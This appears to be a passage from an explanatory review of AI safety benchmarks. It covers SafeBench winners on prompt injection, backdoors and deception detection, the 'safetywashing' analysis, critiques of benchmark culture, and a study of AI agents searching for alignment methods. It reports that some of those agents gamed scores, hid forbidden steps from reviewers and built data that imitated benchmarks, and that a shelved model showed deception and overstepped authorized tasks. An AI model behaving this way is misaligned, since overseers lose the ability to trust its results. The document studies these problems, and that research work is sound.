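On several of the six tasks where performance recovered, the largest PaLM model was still no better than the smallest, but adding one worked example to the prompt was enough to stop the decline on the four remaining tasks. The prize therefore found real faults in the models of 2022, but most of the trends poorly predicted how larger models would perform.

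Researchers kept studying the question after most of the answers no longer held. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes tasks on which models do worse when they reason longer before answering. Prompt injection also remained a research problem, and a test for it won a first prize in the next contest.

### SafeBench

In March 2024 the Center for AI Safety opened SafeBench, a contest funded by the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences that offered $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks. The judges considered how clearly a benchmark assessed safety, how beneficial progress on it would be, and how easy it was to score. The contest drew nearly a hundred entries. *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, lists three first prizes of $50,000 and five second prizes of $20,000.

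| Winner | Prize | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | first | breaking into computer systems in 40 security exercises |
| AgentDojo | first | resisting commands hidden in data that an agent reads |
| BackdoorLLM | first | attacks that plant hidden triggers in a model |
| CVE-Bench | second | exploiting 40 known flaws in web applications |
| JailBreakV | second | resisting attacks that use text and images |
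| Poser | second | detecting deceptive models from their internal workings |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | second | a model's knowledge of itself and its situation |
| BioLP-bench | second | finding errors in biology laboratory instructions |

Cybench has the clearest record of use. Its exercises come from capture-the-flag contests, in which people break into deliberately vulnerable systems to find a hidden string of text. Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize* names the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes and Anthropic as users. According to *BountyBench* (2025), Cybench was the only open-source cybersecurity benchmark in the two institutes' joint pre-release tests of models. All three were already using Cybench when the judges announced the winners, so the prize rewarded a benchmark that had already proved useful. The prize may still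 have encouraged the weaker entrants, but nobody has measured that.

Cybench soon became too easy. *Section 3*, a set of online notes on an Anthropic safety document, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of the exercises Anthropic ran, and that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview solved all of them. Anthropic no longer considers the benchmark informative enough about its strongest models. Capability benchmarks usually become too easy, and Cybench measures capability even though people use it for safety. A model with a higher score could help an attacker more, so the company with the best score has the most misuse to guard against.

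### Testing the safety tests

Ren and colleagues asked whether benchmarks labeled "safety" measure anything that capability benchmarks don't. If not, a company can train a larger model, raise its safety scores along with its other scores, and advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

They took 26 chat models and their scores on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the scores on a common scale, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best captures how the models differ:

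cᵢ = w₁zᵢ₁ + w₂zᵢ₂ + … + w₁₂zᵢ₁₂

Here zᵢⱼ is model i's adjusted score on benchmark j, the w's are the weights, and cᵢ is the model's capability score. The capability score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the 12 benchmarks.

Next, they compared the order of the models by capability with their order on each safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

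In this formula, n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Ren and colleagues treated a correlation below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Benchmark | What it is said to measure | Correlation with capability |
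|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | alignment with human preferences | 78.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | alignment with human preferences | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | equal treatment in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | resisting people's attempts to bypass safeguards | −31.4% |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
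| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing" (2024) found that about half of the safety benchmarks it examined closely tracked general capability. One of these was ETHICS, which Dan Hendrycks, a co-author of the paper, had helped create. Benchmarks that correlate negatively with capability are more useful for safety research, because larger models do worse on them and more computing power won't solve the problem. The Inverse Scaling Prize had, in effect, paid people to look for such benchmarks.

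The correlation between a safety benchmark and general capability can also change sign. When TruthfulQA was new, larger models gave fewer truthful answers, and McKenzie and colleagues cite this as an early case of inverse scaling. By 2024, TruthfulQA scores rose with capability almost as reliably as scores on a mathematics test. A correlation found in one generation of models may therefore not hold for later ones, and Ren and colleagues recommend measuring it again as training methods change.

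The correlations are imprecise because the study covered only 26 models. The 95% confidence interval for Chatbot Arena's 62% runs from about 31% to 81%, and for Discrim-Eval's 33% from about −6% to 64%. The study can distinguish ETHICS from the sycophancy test, but it can't distinguish between benchmarks close to the 40% line. The companies with the most computing power may also spend the most on safety, which would produce a correlation even if the benchmark measured safety well. But this can't fully explain the results, because TruthfulQA had a correlation of 69.7% among base models, which have had no safety training.

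A benchmark whose scores correlate with capability can still measure something people need. Hallucinations, for example, harm users even if larger models have fewer of them. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that safety researchers should work on problems that scale won't fix.

Their remedy is to report each new benchmark's correlation with capability and to design benchmarks that control for capability from the start. Tests of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, show how. The Brier score, a popular measure on which lower is better, is the average squared gap between the confidence a model gives an answer and the result, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. It is the sum of two parts:

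Brier score = E[(p − c)²] + E[p(1 − p)]

Here c is the stated confidence, p is how often the model is right when it states that confidence, and E is the average over all answers. A model that states 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09, while one that states 60% and is right 60% of the time scores 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first gets a better Brier score because it is right more often. The first term alone, E[(p − c)²], is zero for both models, as a calibration measure should be. In the experiments, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on language models, while a measure based on the first term had a 20.1% correlation.

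Ren and colleagues doubt that warnings from a benchmark's makers are enough to prevent misuse. BBQ, a test for bias, includes a set of questions intended only as a comparison for the real test. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported results on the comparison questions as a safety measure, although scores on them had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

### The argument from ideas not yet useful

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) made a more radical criticism in the position paper *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*. The twelve researchers include Peter Norvig, who had withdrawn the claim about contest winners at Google, and Arvind Narayanan, who had helped identify people in the Netflix data. They accept that benchmarks worked extremely well for capability but doubt that the same method will work for safety.

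Lotfi and colleagues take their central idea from biology. Exaptation is the reuse of a trait for something other than what it evolved for, as when bones from the jaw of early mammals became part of the ear. Ideas can be reused in a similar way. The mathematics behind backpropagation, the method by which neural networks learn from their errors, appeared in Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis on rounding errors. An idea has to survive until someone finds a use for it, and if reviewers and funders mainly reward high scores, people will drop ideas that are not yet competitive. Lotfi and colleagues call this loss an "exaptation tax".

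Lotfi and colleagues then argue that the tax is higher for safety. Whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on who is judging, and the rules of Go are fixed before anyone plays. But people disagree about what it means for a system to be "aligned" (roughly, to act as people intend or value) or "safe". They say that people must construct these standards through deliberation. Until that happens, a benchmark will speed up progress towards whichever definition catches on first. Researchers have decades of experience connecting capability scores to real progress, but nothing comparable for safety.

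Fairness is their clearest example, since researchers have proved that some reasonable definitions conflict. Suppose a program flags people as likely to default on a loan. If a share q of a group will default, the program catches a share s of the defaulters, and a share v of the people it flags do default, then the share of reliable borrowers it wrongly flags must be

false alarm rate = (q/(1 − q)) × ((1 − v)/v) × s

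Suppose a program predicts who will default on a loan. In each of two groups, 80% of the people it flags do default, and it flags 80% of those who default, so it seems to treat the groups equally. But if 20% of one group and 50% of the other default, it wrongly flags 5% of the people who would have repaid in the first group and 20% in the second. No engineering can remove this difference while the other rates stay the same. Somebody has to decide which kind of equality matters, and the designers of a leaderboard make that decision when they choose which kind to score.

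The distinction between capability and safety benchmarks is less sharp than Lotfi and colleagues make it. Capability scores also depend on human decisions, as ImageNet's single labels and GLUE's definition of "understanding" showed. Some safety questions have plain answers, such as whether a model obeyed a command hidden in a document. Deciding which of these questions together define "safe" is harder.

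### Their replies to objections

Lotfi and colleagues answer five objections, one of which is that benchmark culture produced today's AI. They reply that it drew on ideas others had kept alive. Neural networks survived two long slumps because a few researchers persisted with them. This is a good reply, but the ImageNet contest also supports the objection, because it finally convinced the sceptics. Their examples also suggest that the pressure to beat benchmarks sometimes did little to hold back new ideas. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, an influential way to produce images, was accepted by the conference even though it claimed no superiority over existing methods and one reviewer thought it might be too weak.

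Another objection is that nobody can observe the ideas a field has lost, so nobody could disprove the argument. Lotfi and colleagues concede that they can't point to a particular loss. They compare the situation to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will prove essential, and cite evidence that AI research has become narrower. They acknowledge that computing costs and the success of current methods also contribute to this. The comparison justifies keeping some variety, but it doesn't show how much to keep, or that benchmarks caused most of the loss.

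Lotfi and colleagues want conferences to run several rankings in parallel, such as one for novelty and one for scores, and accept the best papers from each. They also suggest choosing at random among papers of nearly equal quality, and funding exploratory work for a limited time with later checks. Critics could object that this protects unproductive research. Lotfi and colleagues admit that they can't distinguish a neglected good idea from one that deserves neglect, but reply that work would still have to be excellent by some standard. This is their weakest answer, because reviewers in language research gave high marks to work from their own school of thought before DARPA's evaluations, and a ranking for novelty could bring that problem back.

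Some people say rich laboratories already give researchers freedom to explore. Others fairly reply that those laboratories then choose the questions for everyone, and may underinvest in safety work that benefits their competitors as much as themselves.

The last objection is that safety needs more measurement. Lotfi and colleagues agree, but they don't want people to use a score to decide which research survives until someone has shown that it tracks the real goal. This is their strongest point, and the results on safetywashing support it. They also warn that an evaluation method is much harder to change once it is part of the law. The European Union's AI Act already refers to benchmarks in its criteria for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks.

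### AI agents that raise safety scores

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) shows how far score-keeping can go in safety research. Researchers from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten faults in small open models. The faults included deception, sycophancy, prompt injection and hallucination.

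For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed methods and tried them out for up to 48 hours. Each trial had about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks and shared a leaderboard. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

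A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent could not win by ignoring one benchmark.

Chen and colleagues took several precautions that earlier contests lacked. They rejected any method that significantly lowered a model's scores on mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and they hid one benchmark per fault from the agents. They also tested the best methods on models up to 4.7 times larger and with Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model in simulated situations designed to provoke bad behaviour. On the hidden benchmarks, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. The chosen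 methods also did better in almost all Petri audits, and their gains carried over to the larger models. When the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so it included some luck. More surprisingly, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

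Chen and colleagues also detected cheating by the agents in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs they monitored, and they excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Companies could gain in the same way by entering many variants in Chatbot Arena. Other agents hid a forbidden step from the reviewer or built training data that imitated the benchmark.

This is strong evidence against the broad claim that researchers can't make progress on safety by chasing scores. But Chen and colleagues chose faults that already had public benchmarks, and they expect people to go on choosing or building the benchmarks while agents search for methods. Deception had already been defined as saying something under pressure that the model privately knows to be false. The definition of social bias, letting a person's demographic group influence what the model writes, is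 more open to dispute. So the agents solved problems that were already fully defined, or treated as if they were.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the danger when no such test exists. Even without trying to sabotage the work, AI systems doing alignment research could produce convincing results with errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice. A company would then train its next model, wrongly believing it was safe. Models' poor results on TASTE, which tests how well they judge safety proposals, make this risk more plausible.

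### OpenAI shelves a model

According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of internal safety tests. It had planned to release the model commercially in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal, the source for the Reuters article, described more deception and difficulty staying within authorized tasks.

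The decision is evidence against the claim that companies care only about capability scores, and it fits Stanford HAI's caution that much safety testing never appears on shared benchmarks. It also shows how a release test differs from a leaderboard. The test only determines whether a model is good enough, so a company gains nothing from a narrow lead over a rival.

OpenAI set the standard itself, and outsiders had no public ranking to check it against. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195* (2026). A developer whose model fails a test can correct the fault or train the model until the test no longer detects it. Only a test not used in training can show which of these happened, which is why Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from their agents.
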